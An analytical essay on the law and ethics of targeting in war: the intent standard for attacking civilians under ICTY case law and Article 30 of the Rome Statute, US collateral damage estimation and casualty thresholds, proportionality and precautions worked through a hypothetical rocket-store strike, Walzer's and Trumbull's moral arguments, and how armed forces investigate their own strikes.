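Under Article 85(3) of Additional Protocol I, "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach, which states must prosecute, if the attack causes death or serious injury. The treaty does not define "wilfully". In the comments on the Opinio Juris blog post *Targeting and the Concept of "Intent"*, international law professor Kevin Jon Heller points out that the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol defines the word to include recklessness. ICRC lawyers wrote the commentary after the negotiations ended. Jens Ohlin, a law professor, argues in the Michigan Journal of International Law (2013) that the negotiators never considered *dolus eventualis*.

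The commentary mattered at the ICTY, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, because the tribunal's statute did not list attacks on civilians as a crime and its judges took the crime from the Additional Protocols (van der Wilt, 2021, *Towards a Better Understanding of the Concept of 'Indiscriminate Attack'*). In the early trials of Tihomir Blaškić and Dario Kordić, the judges required a deliberate attack by someone who knew, or could not possibly have failed to know, that the targets were civilians. In 2005 the judges who tried Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town required an intent to make civilians or civilian objects the target. They did not decide whether anything less would be enough, because the case did not raise the question.

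The judges in the Galić case had meanwhile adopted the commentary's definition, and the appeal judges accepted it. By 2013 the judges trying Jadranko Prlić, a Bosnian Croat leader, treated the matter as settled. They wrote that intent "encompasses dolus eventualis whilst excluding negligence", in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, an online legal database. They described *dolus eventualis* as being unsure that a result will follow but accepting it if it does.

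*Dolus eventualis* differs slightly from recklessness. Van der Wilt cites the criminal lawyer George Fletcher's observation that *dolus eventualis* concerns a person's attitude to the harm, while recklessness focuses on what he knows. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend, confident that nothing is coming, may be reckless without having accepted a collision. Many writers still treat the two as equivalent, and the difference seldom affects the argument about targeting.

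The ICTY used a similar standard for people who give orders. Just Security reports that the appeal judges in the Blaškić case held that someone who orders an act, aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will result, has accepted that crime. This ruling is about when a commander is responsible for what his men do, and does not establish that an attack on a military target becomes an attack on civilians because he foresaw their deaths. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, also challenges the inference from the tribunal's rulings that recklessness is enough for war crimes in general, as well as the usual account of how tribunals' judgments contribute to customary law.

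### Article 30 of the Rome Statute

The states that negotiated the Rome Statute in 1998 chose a stricter default. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, and defines them separately for different parts of a crime. A person must mean to engage in the conduct. He must also either mean to cause the consequence or be aware that it will occur, and he must be aware of any relevant circumstance, such as a victim's civilian status.

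According to Just Security, the states at Rome excluded both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*. Van der Wilt reads the article the same way but notes that scholars have disagreed, and Ohlin found substantial disagreement in the case law. Ohlin attributes part of the confusion to legal training. Many civil-law countries treat *dolus eventualis* as a kind of *dolus*, or intent, so lawyers there find it normal to say that a person intends a harm he merely accepts, while to an American criminal lawyer the idea is close to nonsense. The narrower reading fits the text better, because someone who thinks a death *may* follow is not aware that it *will*.

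But Article 30 is only a default. In the comments on Ohlin's post, the law professor John Dehn argues against Heller that the ban on intentionally attacking civilians displaces Article 30 by requiring more. The ICC's judges have moved partway towards this view. In a passage that the Case Matrix Network quotes, they treat the intent to make civilians the object of attack as an addition to Article 30's requirements, and say the offence covers "first and foremost" *dolus directus* of the first degree, the civil-law term for purpose.

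### Ohlin's argument against a wider reading

Ohlin set out his objection briefly in Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), after an American aircraft mistook a hospital in Afghanistan for a building held by insurgents and killed 42 people. Human Rights Watch's Asia policy director had argued that there were precedents for prosecuting recklessness as a war crime. Ohlin thought the crew might well have been reckless, but he did not think recklessness could count as intent. His argument goes like this:

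1. Commanders often launch lawful strikes knowing that civilians will die. The proportionality rule assumes this, since it asks them to weigh the deaths they expect.
2. Knowledge is a more serious state of mind than recklessness. A court that accepts recklessness as intent must therefore accept knowledge too.
3. A commander who knows that civilians will die then intends to kill them, and has intentionally directed an attack against civilians.
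4. The ban on attacking civilians makes no exception for small numbers or large military gains, so he is guilty even if the harm was proportionate.
5. A prosecutor would never need to prove that the harm was excessive, and the proportionality rule would have nothing left to do.

The wide reading would also make the crime broader than the rule it enforces, so a commander could go to prison for a strike that the law of armed conflict allowed. War crimes are normally narrower than the underlying rules. The Statute's crime of excessive harm, for example, covers only harm that is "clearly" excessive. Ohlin adds that the wide reading undermines the doctrine of double effect, and with it the distinction between terrorists who set out to kill civilians and soldiers who foresee that some will die.

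Recklessness means taking an *unjustified* risk, so one could reject the argument's second step by treating a proportionate strike as a justified risk. But this clears the lawful commander only by making proportionality part of the test for whether he attacked civilians. The proportionality rule would merge with the rule against attacking civilians, and disproportionate strikes would become attacks on civilians. In civil wars, prosecutors could then punish excessive incidental harm, which the Rome Statute does not list as a crime in those wars.

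### Deaths and civilian status

Adil Haque's reply, in the comments on the same post, is better. He agrees that nobody can direct an attack at something by accident, so "directing" needs no further mental element. He takes "intentionally" to apply instead to the target's being civilian. The crime of recklessly attacking civilians, as he defines it, would have three parts: a person directs an attack at people, those people are civilians, and he disregards a grave risk that they are. A commander who bombs a barracks, knowing that the cleaner inside will die, has not directed his attack at the cleaner, so the question of whether he knew she was a civilian does not arise.

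Ohlin answered with a case in which ten combatants are in a flat with one civilian. The attackers have only one way to defeat the combatants, and it will almost certainly kill her. Ohlin thought that if intent included knowledge, the attackers would have intended her to be the object of attack, because the word "object" is tied to intent. Haque replied that if she ran out of the flat, the attackers would presumably still fire at the flat and not at her. Haque's reply does not depend on how certain the attackers are that she will die.

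In *Ohlin on Targeting and the Concept of Intent*, an Opinio Juris post about the 2013 article, Heller agreed with Ohlin about recklessness but held that knowledge counts as intent in targeting. This position alone does not answer Ohlin's argument, because the commander of a lawful strike often knows that civilians will die. Raising the standard from recklessness to knowledge would spare only commanders who were unsure whether civilians would die.

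Heller's later post on Opinio Juris, *Thoughts on Jens's Post about the Kunduz Attack*, does answer it by separating the parts of the crime. The conduct is directing an attack at a particular group of people, and the attacker must mean to do that. The circumstance is that the group is civilian, and the attacker need only know this. The crime has no consequence element because nobody has to be hurt, so an attacker's knowledge that people will die does not establish that he directed the attack at them.

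Heller's reading also explains why purpose cannot be the standard for every part of the crime. Suppose a machine-gunner has orders to shoot everyone on a road, and he can see that the people coming towards him are farmers. He would shoot soldiers just as readily, so their being civilians is not his reason for firing. On this reading he is guilty because he means to hit these people and knows they are civilians. If a court required proof that he shot them *because* they were civilians, it might have to acquit him.

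Ohlin accepted this version, while pointing out that it keeps purpose as the foundation of the crime. Heller agreed. Ohlin was still worried because several ICTY chambers had not made this foundation explicit. Courts do sometimes lose sight of it, and Van der Wilt finds an example in the ICC's Katanga judgment. The attackers had shot civilians who were fleeing alongside soldiers. The judges wrote that the attackers knew these deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events, and that the loss of life was excessive compared with the military advantage. Van der Wilt objects that the judges were confusing attacks on civilians with incidental harm, which is not a crime under the Statute in a civil war. A 2008 decision in the same case had distinguished an attack on civilians from an attack aimed only at a military objective by attackers who knew that civilians would or might die.

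Ohlin's argument therefore succeeds against any reading on which foreseeing deaths is enough, whether that foresight is knowledge or only recklessness. It does not rule out a crime of attacking people while reckless about whether they are civilians. At the ICC, the obstacle to that crime is Article 30, which requires the attacker to be aware that the people are civilians. Ohlin would have states create a separate offence of recklessly attacking civilians, partly so that its name would mark the moral difference from killing them on purpose.

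Haque's and Heller's replies depend on being able to say whom an attack is directed at. Changing the required state of mind would not settle the disagreement between Daniele and Sari over residential towers.

### A house that is probably a military post

Suppose a commander fires at a house that he thinks is 60% likely to be a military post, and a family turns out to be living there. He did not act with the purpose of attacking civilians, because he was trying to hit enemy soldiers. He also did not know that the occupants were civilians, because he thought there was only a 40% chance that they were. A court could therefore convict him only if recklessness counts as intent.

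| | Must aim at the victims and know they are civilians | Must aim at the victims and be reckless about whether they are civilians | Need only know that civilians will die, or be reckless about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer bombs the flats to kill the residents | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Officer bombs the rockets, certain that residents will die, and the harm is proportionate | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, if Ohlin is right |
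| Commander fires at the 60% house and hits a family | Not guilty | Guilty if the risk was unjustified | Guilty if the risk was unjustified |

Whether the risk was unjustified depends on more than the 60% figure. If machine-gun fire is coming from the direction of the house and the commander's soldiers are dying, firing back may be reasonable. If he could have watched the house from a drone for another hour with no disadvantage, firing is probably not reasonable. *Dolus eventualis* also depends on his attitude. A commander who thinks "if it's a family, so be it" has accepted the result, but one who has talked himself into believing, on the same evidence, that the house must be a post may not have.

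The knowledge standard stays lenient even when the odds are much worse. A commander who thinks the house is only 20% likely to be a post believes he is probably firing at a family, but he is not practically certain of it. A court may well disbelieve him when he says he hoped to hit soldiers, but if it believes him, it has to acquit. The standard also gives him a reason not to look more closely, since a second drone pass might turn his suspicion into knowledge.

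He has very likely still broken the law of armed conflict, since the Protocol's presumption about houses and its duty to verify targets both apply to him. But the presumption doesn't mean he knew who was in the house. The ICTY was sometimes less demanding about knowledge. In one case that the Case Matrix Network quotes, police shot an unarmed man at his open front door, and the appeal judges were satisfied that the killers "were aware or should have been aware" that he was taking no part in the hostilities. "Should have been aware" could cover a commander who never noticed the risk, which is closer to negligence than to recklessness.

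Some lawyers would use a different argument to hold the reckless commander responsible. Geoffrey Corn, an expert witness in the ICTY's trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, compared the proportionality rule with implied malice in the common law of murder, which allows a court to treat a defendant who showed wanton disregard for life as if he had acted with malice, although he had no express intent to kill. In Corn's analogy, the law attributes an improper purpose to a commander who disregards the consequences of his attack. This may fairly describe how serious his wrong is, but it is a fiction about his purpose, and calling the offence recklessness would be more accurate.

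### What the public calls intentional

Outside the law, people readily call foreseen harm intentional, but not consistently. The philosopher Joshua Knobe reported in 2003 that people judging a company chairman were more likely to call a side effect of his policy intentional if it harmed the environment than if it helped it. In *Inferring Intentions from Consequences* (*Journal of Experimental Political Science*, 2020), Chu, Holmes and Traven tested whether this asymmetry, known as the Knobe effect, extends to war.

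Their participants read about Alex, an American commander in Iraq who has found an insurgent weapons facility. In one version, his team concludes that destroying it will also kill about 15 civilians the insurgents are holding captive. Alex replies that he knows they will be killed but doesn't care, and just wants to get rid of the weapons. He orders the operation, and 13 civilians die. In the matching version, the operation saves the captives, and Alex again doesn't care. Other versions raised the number killed or saved to 132, or replaced the captives with a UNESCO heritage site. Each participant read one version and judged whether Alex had *intentionally* killed or saved the civilians, or destroyed or protected the site, and how strongly they felt about it.

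The main sample was 783 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The response table in the online appendix to *Inferring Intentions from Consequences* combines the civilian and heritage versions. About 79% of those who read about a bad side effect called it intentional, compared with about 36% of those who read about a good one. The average ratings differed by about 1.7 points on a six-point scale. In the first group, 34% felt very strongly that the effect was intentional, compared with 9% in the second. An earlier survey of 328 university students, which did not vary the number of civilians, showed the same pattern.

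If participants had treated knowledge as sufficient for intention, they would have judged the rescue as intentional as the killing, because Alex knows what will happen in every version. Their answers therefore don't show public support for a knowledge standard. The more immoral participants thought the order, the more intentional they thought the side effect, and Chu and colleagues take this as evidence that moral intuitions help to produce this difference between the cases. But their experiment varied the outcome, not the moral judgment itself, so some participants may have condemned Alex because they already thought he meant to kill. Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about whether people who answer this way misapply the concept of intention or use it correctly to assign blame, and Chu and colleagues take no side.

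The sample was not representative of the American public. Its median age was 32, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 46% to 27%. Alex is also an unusually callous commander. No version of the story included an officer who agonised over the captives and looked for another way, and participants might have judged such an officer differently.

People respond to differences in intent when descriptions make them explicit. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* describes six survey experiments from Roblin's doctoral dissertation, two of them with nationally representative samples. Support for using force fell when civilian deaths were described as foreseeable rather than accidental.

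Chu and colleagues asked whether Alex intentionally *killed* the civilians, which is a question about a consequence. On Heller's reading, the war crime depends on whether he meant to *attack* them. Someone could consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Article 30 would support both answers, since it counts a consequence as intended if the person knows it will follow.

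## Estimating civilian harm and weighing it against military advantage

An officer who aims only at a military target, such as rockets, can still break the proportionality rule. Armed forces forecast civilian harm through a staff procedure that uses tables and a formula, but they have no formula for deciding how much harm a given military advantage justifies.

### How US analysts estimate casualties

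Collateral damage estimation predicts the civilian harm from a planned strike before anyone approves it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US forces, divides the work into five levels. At each of the first four, an analyst marks the area around the target where the weapon poses an unacceptable risk, then looks for civilians and civilian objects inside it. If he finds none, he records a "low" estimate and can usually stop. Otherwise he moves to the next level, where the area is smaller because the planners accept tighter restrictions on the weapon and how they use it.

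At level 1, the analyst first checks that someone has positively identified the target and that it is a valid military target under the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. If either check fails, the process stops. The analyst then draws the widest area, using one radius that covers nearly every non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. Level 2 uses a radius for precision-guided weapons in general, and level 3 uses one for the particular warhead and fuze. At level 4, the planners normally set the bomb to explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments, and the analyst considers how solidly the neighbouring buildings are built. The analyst does not estimate the number of casualties until level 5.

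A "low" rating still allows some risk. For the first three levels, the Joint Chiefs set the limit at a 10% chance that fragments will seriously wound someone standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform. For level 4, the limit is 1% structural damage to a nearby building, because people indoors are hurt mainly when buildings collapse on them.

Some targets go to level 5 whatever the other levels show, including any that serve both military and civilian purposes. A block of flats with rockets in the basement would probably qualify. For each affected building, the analyst calculates:

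expected casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The number of people comes from a population table for the region. The table lists types of building, such as apartment blocks, schools, hospitals and restaurants, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. If the analyst has better information about a particular building, he uses that instead. The casualty factor is 0.25 for people indoors near the edge of the affected area and 1 for everyone else, but it is always 1 for a dual-use target itself. The analyst adds up the figures for the buildings, includes any human shields he knows of, and rounds up.

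Invented figures for the rocket store show how this works. Suppose the block has 10,000 square feet of floor space, with two people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. The large bomb affects 40% of the building and the small bomb 10%. Option A then gives 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 casualties, and Option B gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. ("Casualties" usually includes the wounded, but the example counts them all as deaths.)

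Half of the estimated deaths in Option A result from attacking at night, since the formula gives only four deaths for the large bomb by day. An officer who could have used that bomb by day would have to explain why he waited for night. In this example, the only aircraft able to carry it is too slow to survive a daylight flight.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs warn commanders never to treat the result as a precise casualty count. Some of the method's simplifications, such as rounding the radii up, exaggerate the danger, but several of its omissions can make a strike look much safer than it is.

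The most important source of error is misidentification. If analysts mistake a family's house for a militia post, they will treat the people inside as fighters and leave them out of the estimate. The worksheet could then show zero expected casualties for a strike that kills the whole family. The Joint Chiefs report that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, a problem the tables and radii do little to address.

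The method also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and the occupants of passing cars, and it assumes that weapons work as designed. US forces do not have to make a formal estimate for tank guns, machine-guns and most aircraft cannon, although the legal rules still apply to these weapons. When time is short, a forward observer or an aircrew may make a spoken estimate, which the Joint Chiefs describe as a degraded form of the procedure.

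The method also leaves out deaths from secondary explosions, such as those set off when a bomb hits a weapons cache, because analysts can't reliably predict them. This matters especially for the rocket store, where a small bomb could set off the rockets and bring down the whole block, but the worksheet would still show one death. The officer has to account for that risk himself. Suppose his engineers have told him that these rockets are very unlikely to explode, so the figures of 8 and 1 stand.

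The formula also omits deaths that occur later and elsewhere, because it counts only people within the weapon's radius. Specialists make separate estimates for toxic clouds and for floods from broken dams, and the analyst adds these to the total. But the formula does not count patients who die because a strike on a power station cuts electricity to a hospital across the city. The commander must still consider those deaths if he can foresee them. The Joint Chiefs state that nothing in the method changes anyone's obligations under the law of war, so he can't use a low estimate as an excuse.

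### Casualty thresholds

The analyst compares his estimate with a casualty threshold, which US doctrine called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Under the 2015 instruction, a strike above the threshold needed approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that power. If the estimate was at or below the threshold only at certain hours, the analyst added a restriction such as "day attack only". With a threshold of five, the officer's own commander might be able to approve Option B, while Option A would have to go to the defence secretary or the president.

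The threshold determines who can approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. Under a threshold of five, killing four civilians to destroy one lorry could still be excessive, while a strike expected to kill twenty could be lawful if it would stop a major offensive. The threshold also applies to each strike separately, so local commanders could approve a hundred strikes with a combined forecast of 500 deaths without a senior official reviewing any of them.

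Requiring senior approval for a strike does not ensure that anyone will refuse it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had to approve any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all.

US limits were tighter at the start of the air war against the Islamic State group. By January 2016 the United States had carried out about 7,400 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria and acknowledged 15 civilian deaths, according to Crawford (2016), who noted that the numbers were disputed. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) links a later loosening of the limits to a strategy of retaking Ramadi, raiding the group's leaders and pressuring Raqqa. Some targets had a value of zero, meaning that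 US forces could strike them only if there was no chance of killing a civilian. American press reports put the new limit for others at ten expected civilian deaths.

The known figures for Israel's war in Gaza come from the press. In April 2024 the magazine +972 cited intelligence officers who said that, early in the war, the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior Hamas fighter, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024, from military records and interviews, that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers put up to 20 civilians at risk in each strike. The newspaper also reported that the limit in earlier wars had often been zero and sometimes five. Another order limited the number of civilians put at risk to 500 a day, but the army lifted that limit within days.

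The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack, but said that its forces had followed the law and judged targets individually. If the reports are right, a limit of 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a fighter of any rank would not by itself prove that a particular strike was disproportionate. But it would mean that an officer could approve up to 20 civilian deaths without a superior asking whether killing one junior fighter justified them.

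### The rules in 2026

US doctrine no longer contains the cut-off value. Defense Daily reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had removed it three years earlier. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told the publication that commanders with a threshold have to discuss acceptable harm before they enter a theatre of war. The Pentagon answered that its estimation process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method with strike data. This does not fully answer Holewinski, because commanders who accurately forecast eight deaths must still judge whether eight is too many.

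In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, still cites three documents from before the current administration: a 2016 executive order on civilian casualties, a 2023 instruction on reducing and responding to civilian harm, and the law of war manual as updated in July 2023. Meanwhile, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has cut most of the staff who worked on civilian harm, as ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) describes.

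The annual report gives no casualty threshold. If commanders still use one, it is probably in classified rules for particular operations, where they had to look for it under the 2015 instruction.

The Department of War attributes 153 civilian deaths to three US airstrikes in Yemen in April 2025, including 80 at the port of Ras Isa. It does not disclose how many deaths the planners expected or what military advantage they hoped to gain, so nobody can tell from the report whether the strikes were proportionate.

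### What goes on each side of the scale

The advantage must be "concrete and direct". According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, this means it must be substantial and relatively close, which excludes advantages that are barely perceptible or would appear only in the long term. The officer may count the rockets he expects to destroy and the attacks they would have made possible, but not a hope that the bombing will help end the war by discouraging the enemy's supporters.

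But he can judge his strike as part of a larger attack. When they joined the Protocol, several states declared that they would assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. If destroying the store is one step in an operation to stop rocket fire along a front, he can count its contribution to that operation.

"Excessive" is hard to apply because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The Protocol does not say how many lives a rocket store or a bridge is worth. Harm is judged relative to the advantage, so even a few deaths can be excessive if the gain is trivial. Lawyers disagree about whether a very large advantage can justify extensive civilian losses. The ICRC's commentary says it never can, while others reply that the treaty prohibits excessive harm, and that extensive harm is not always excessive.

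Because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, the judges in the Galić case asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information he had, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The ICTY prosecutor's committee on the Kosovo bombing had used a similar test in 2000, based on the "reasonable military commander". Under either test, a commander can't defend himself by saying he sincerely believed that destroying a lorry justified a hundred civilian deaths.

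Because the rule concerns expected harm, investigators must consider only the information available at the time of the decision, as Broude and Levy explain in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (2019). Investigators who know the death toll may find this hard, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out.

### Comparing options A and B

The officer has to answer two questions about Option A. Under the proportionality test, he must decide whether eight expected deaths are excessive for a 95% chance of destroying the rockets. Under the duty of precaution, he must decide whether he should use the small bomb instead. An option can pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful. For example, if the small bomb also had a 95% chance of success, he could not justify the seven additional expected deaths, even if eight were not excessive.

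Here the small bomb is less likely to work, so Option A raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points but adds seven expected deaths. Let V be the highest number of expected deaths that would not be excessive if the strike were certain to destroy the store, and assume that this limit falls in proportion to the chance of success. Option A is then proportionate if 8 is no more than 0.95 × V, so V must be at least about 8.4. Option B needs a V of at least 1.25. The seven additional deaths are worth accepting only if 7 is no more than 0.15 × V, which requires a V of about 47 or more.

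| Deaths that certain destruction would justify (V) | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.25 | Excessive | Excessive |
| 1.25 to 8.4 | Excessive | Proportionate |
| 8.4 to 47 | Proportionate, but the seven extra deaths cost more than the extra chance is worth | Proportionate |
| More than 47 | Proportionate, and the extra chance is worth the extra deaths | Proportionate |

The option in the third row adds seven civilian deaths in return for a 15-point higher chance of destroying the store. If an officer would accept 20 deaths to destroy the store, then by his own valuation that increase justifies only three more deaths (15% of 20). He will miss this if he looks only at the totals and sees that eight is well under 20.

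The law does not give V a value, and no court requires commanders to calculate one. The Protocol requires "feasible" precautions, which states generally understand to mean those that are practicable in the circumstances, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account. A lower chance of success is a military consideration, so the officer may give it weight. But if any loss of effectiveness were enough to make a precaution unfeasible, the duty would apply only when the precaution did not reduce effectiveness at all. Weighing the extra deaths against the extra chance of success avoids this result. The Protocol does not expressly require that comparison, but it seems the most sensible reading.

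He should also ask whether he gets only one attempt. Suppose he can see whether the first small bomb worked and drop a second if it didn't. If the second has the same chance of success, the probability that at least one works is 96%. He would need the second only 20% of the time, so the expected deaths rise from 1 to 1.2. This plan is more likely to succeed than Option A and has fewer expected deaths. Choosing A makes sense only if he won't get a second chance, perhaps because the enemy would move the rockets within the hour or smoke would hide the result.

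Governments disagree about where the duty to reduce harm comes from. When NATO (2016) published its targeting doctrine, the United States entered a reservation to a paragraph that grouped this duty with distinction, arguing that it derives from proportionality. The disagreement would matter if it led a commander to think he had met the duty once he had shown that the expected civilian deaths were not excessive. Article 57 of the Protocol sets out the duty to reduce harm and the proportionality rule in separate clauses, and he has to satisfy both.

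### How far experts agree

The reasonable commander standard is useful only if reasonable commanders give roughly similar answers. The committee on the Kosovo bombing doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian lives against military gains in the same way. It thought commanders with different backgrounds might not agree either, but still expected commanders to agree in many cases that harm was clearly disproportionate.

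Twenty years later, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this experimentally in *Unreliable Protection*. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, where one of the researchers works, they surveyed 234 military officers and 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in law or in the philosophy of morality and war. The officers came from two countries, and laypeople took part for comparison. Participants considered dilemmas about how many civilians an attacker may kill as a side effect of striking a legitimate military target.

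The researchers examined whether the experts' answers converged, whether the answers changed with facts that ought to matter, and how well they resisted bias. The academics and the officers responded well to relevant facts, but the laypeople did not. However, neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. *Unreliable Protection* concludes that this casts doubt on the protection civilians receive even from armies that try to obey the rule.

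Experts can respond sensibly to the facts and still disagree widely. One might think that destroying the rocket store would justify 10 deaths, and another that it would justify 60. On learning that the store holds twice as many rockets, they might raise their figures to 20 and 120, which still differ by a factor of six. With the original figures, the first expert would tell the officer to use the small bomb, and the second would let him use the large one.

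This makes the reasonable commander standard less useful in difficult cases. If experienced officers would set very different limits, a judge can seldom say that no reasonable commander would have ordered a particular strike. Judges can still use the standard to condemn extreme cases, because people who disagree about whether the limit is 10 or 60 can agree that it isn't 600. The Rome Statute requires "clearly" excessive harm, which limits the crime to roughly these cases.

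The experiment collected individual judgments, whereas a real commander has a staff, a legal adviser and orders from superiors, which may make decisions within one army more uniform. A casualty threshold certainly makes them more uniform, but officers who all apply a limit of 20 agree only because they were given that number.

A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that experts who disagree this widely are unlikely to offer practical guidance. It proposes looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character. One might then ask whether the officer took the residents' lives as seriously as a decent commander would, without expecting a correct number. This fits how people often judge soldiers, and evidence about the officer's conduct is easier to find than the value of V. But a conscientious commander still has to choose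 between eight expected deaths and one, and two decent people might choose differently.

### Walzer's second intention

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that double effect asks too little of soldiers, because an attacker can avoid intending civilian deaths simply by concentrating on his target and not caring who else dies. Walzer therefore required the attacker to intend both to hit only the military target and to reduce harm to civilians, accepting some risk to himself.

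One of Walzer's examples comes from the memoir of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Richards and his comrades had to clear cellars where German soldiers might be hiding, and the safest method was to throw in a grenade before looking. Because French civilians might be sheltering there too, they shouted a warning first, even though any Germans inside could then come out shooting. Walzer thinks it would not have been enough to throw the grenades and hope the cellars were empty.

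He also discusses the Allied attacks on the heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, which mattered to the German atomic programme. Planners first sent commandos instead of bombers, to spare the people living nearby. All the commandos on the first mission died, but a second party damaged the plant without killing any civilians. After the Germans repaired it, American bombers attacked in November 1943 and killed about twenty Norwegian civilians.

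Suppose the small bomb requires a crew of two to fly by day, which raises each member's chance of being shot down and killed from 1% to 5%. Option B then adds 0.08 expected deaths among the crew and avoids seven among the residents. Walzer would surely expect the crew to take that risk. The law is less definite, because "feasible" precautions take account of danger to the attacker and no treaty specifies how much danger he must accept. The Joint Chiefs likewise ask commanders to balance the risks to the mission, their own forces and civilians, without saying how much weight each deserves.

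Critics object that Walzer does not say precisely how much risk soldiers must accept to spare civilians. He places the limit roughly where any more risk would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. That would require soldiers to accept very heavy losses when an operation is important enough to justify them, and Walzer does not say how many civilian lives each additional risk must save.

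The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and General Amos Yadlin disputed the principle itself in 2005, arguing that soldiers are citizens in uniform and that a state fighting terrorism has a stronger duty to protect them than to protect foreign civilians in territory it does not control. Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care with the other side's civilians as they would with their own fellow citizens. Walzer and Margalit's answer is more persuasive in the case of the residents of the flats. Soldiers have a claim to their state's protection, but that claim doesn't entitle the state to shift the dangers of its operations onto people who never agreed to bear them.

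Philosophers who think intentions are irrelevant to permissibility can accept most of what Walzer asks without accepting his explanation. The residents benefit if the crew flies by day, whether the officer sends it out of concern for them or out of fear of a court martial. On this view, soldiers have a duty to take the risk, and the second intention is a sign that they probably will.

### The innocent bystander objection

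Walzer's second intention makes some civilian deaths avoidable, but a careful officer may still expect to kill somebody. Charles Trumbull, whose case for keeping the legal rule came up earlier, objects to the moral justification for these remaining deaths in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War* (2023). His argument begins with self-defence:

1. Everyone has a right not to be killed.
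2. A person loses that right only by doing something morally relevant that causes or poses a grave and unjust threat to others.
3. Many civilians in war have done nothing of the kind, so they are in the position of innocent bystanders.
4. Most moral philosophers agree that a person may not kill an innocent bystander even to save his own life.
5. The attacker's intentions are facts about him and cannot take away the bystander's right.

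A child asleep above the rockets has not threatened anyone. The officer can truthfully say that he isn't aiming at her and regrets her death, but that gives her no reason to accept being killed. Trumbull concludes that double effect can't justify killing her. In his view, harm to civilians is morally justified only in proportion to their responsibility for an unjust threat, so the officer might be justified in harming a resident who helped bring in the rockets. The problem is especially clear when a state fights armed groups abroad. Trumbull points out that the civilians US forces killed in such operations were not even citizens of an enemy state.

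Defenders of double effect can answer that a right not to be killed may be stronger against some kinds of killing than others. The philosopher Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that someone who harms people as a means treats them as if they were there for his use, which is a distinct wrong. The officer who wants the residents dead to frighten other neighbourhoods treats them this way, while the officer who wants only to destroy the rockets does not. Quinn's point helps explain why the first officer acts worse, but it does not show that the second may attack, since the child can object to being killed even without being used.

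A better reply is that even if a man may not kill a bystander to save himself, it might be permissible to kill one bystander to prevent the deaths of a hundred others. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. On this view, the attack does infringe the bystander's right, but the good at stake is great enough to outweigh it.

This could justify some strikes on the rocket store, though under stricter conditions than the law sets. The officer would need to prevent much more harm than he caused, and his side's war aim would have to be just. Suppose the rockets would otherwise kill 100 people in a town. The small bomb (Option B) would be expected to save 80 of them and kill one civilian. The large bomb (Option A) would be expected to save 15 more people but kill seven more civilians. Someone who thinks that saving two lives cannot justify killing one innocent person, but that saving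 50 can, might accept Option B and reject the switch to Option A.

If no good could outweigh the right, almost any defensive war fought near towns would be wrong, even against an invader who was killing far more innocent people. Trumbull does not ask the law to go that far, but he urges responsible states to take additional measures to avoid killing innocent civilians. For the officer, that would mean treating the legal limit as a minimum standard and looking for ways to lower even Option B's one expected death, such as waiting until the residents have left the building.

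## How armed forces judge their own strikes

Suppose the officer has dropped the large bomb on the rocket store, and a week later a relief agency reports that nine residents died. The first people to investigate will almost certainly belong to his own armed forces. Customary law requires states to investigate war crimes their own forces may have committed. US military rules also require an investigation whenever there is a credible allegation, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of an American strike on a school.

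### What an inquiry asks and what it can see

In the United States, most allegations of civilian harm get only a first assessment, in which military staff decide whether the strike more likely than not caused it. Serious cases may go to an administrative investigation known as a 15-6, after the army regulation that governs it. A commander appoints an officer to find out what happened and why, whether anyone broke the law or the rules of engagement, and what should change. The officer makes recommendations, and the commander decides what to do about them. A 15-6 can lead to a reprimand or the loss of a command, but only a court-martial can convict anyone.

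Other countries divide the work differently. Israel's general staff has a fact-finding body that reports to the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. In Germany, civilian prosecutors make that decision.

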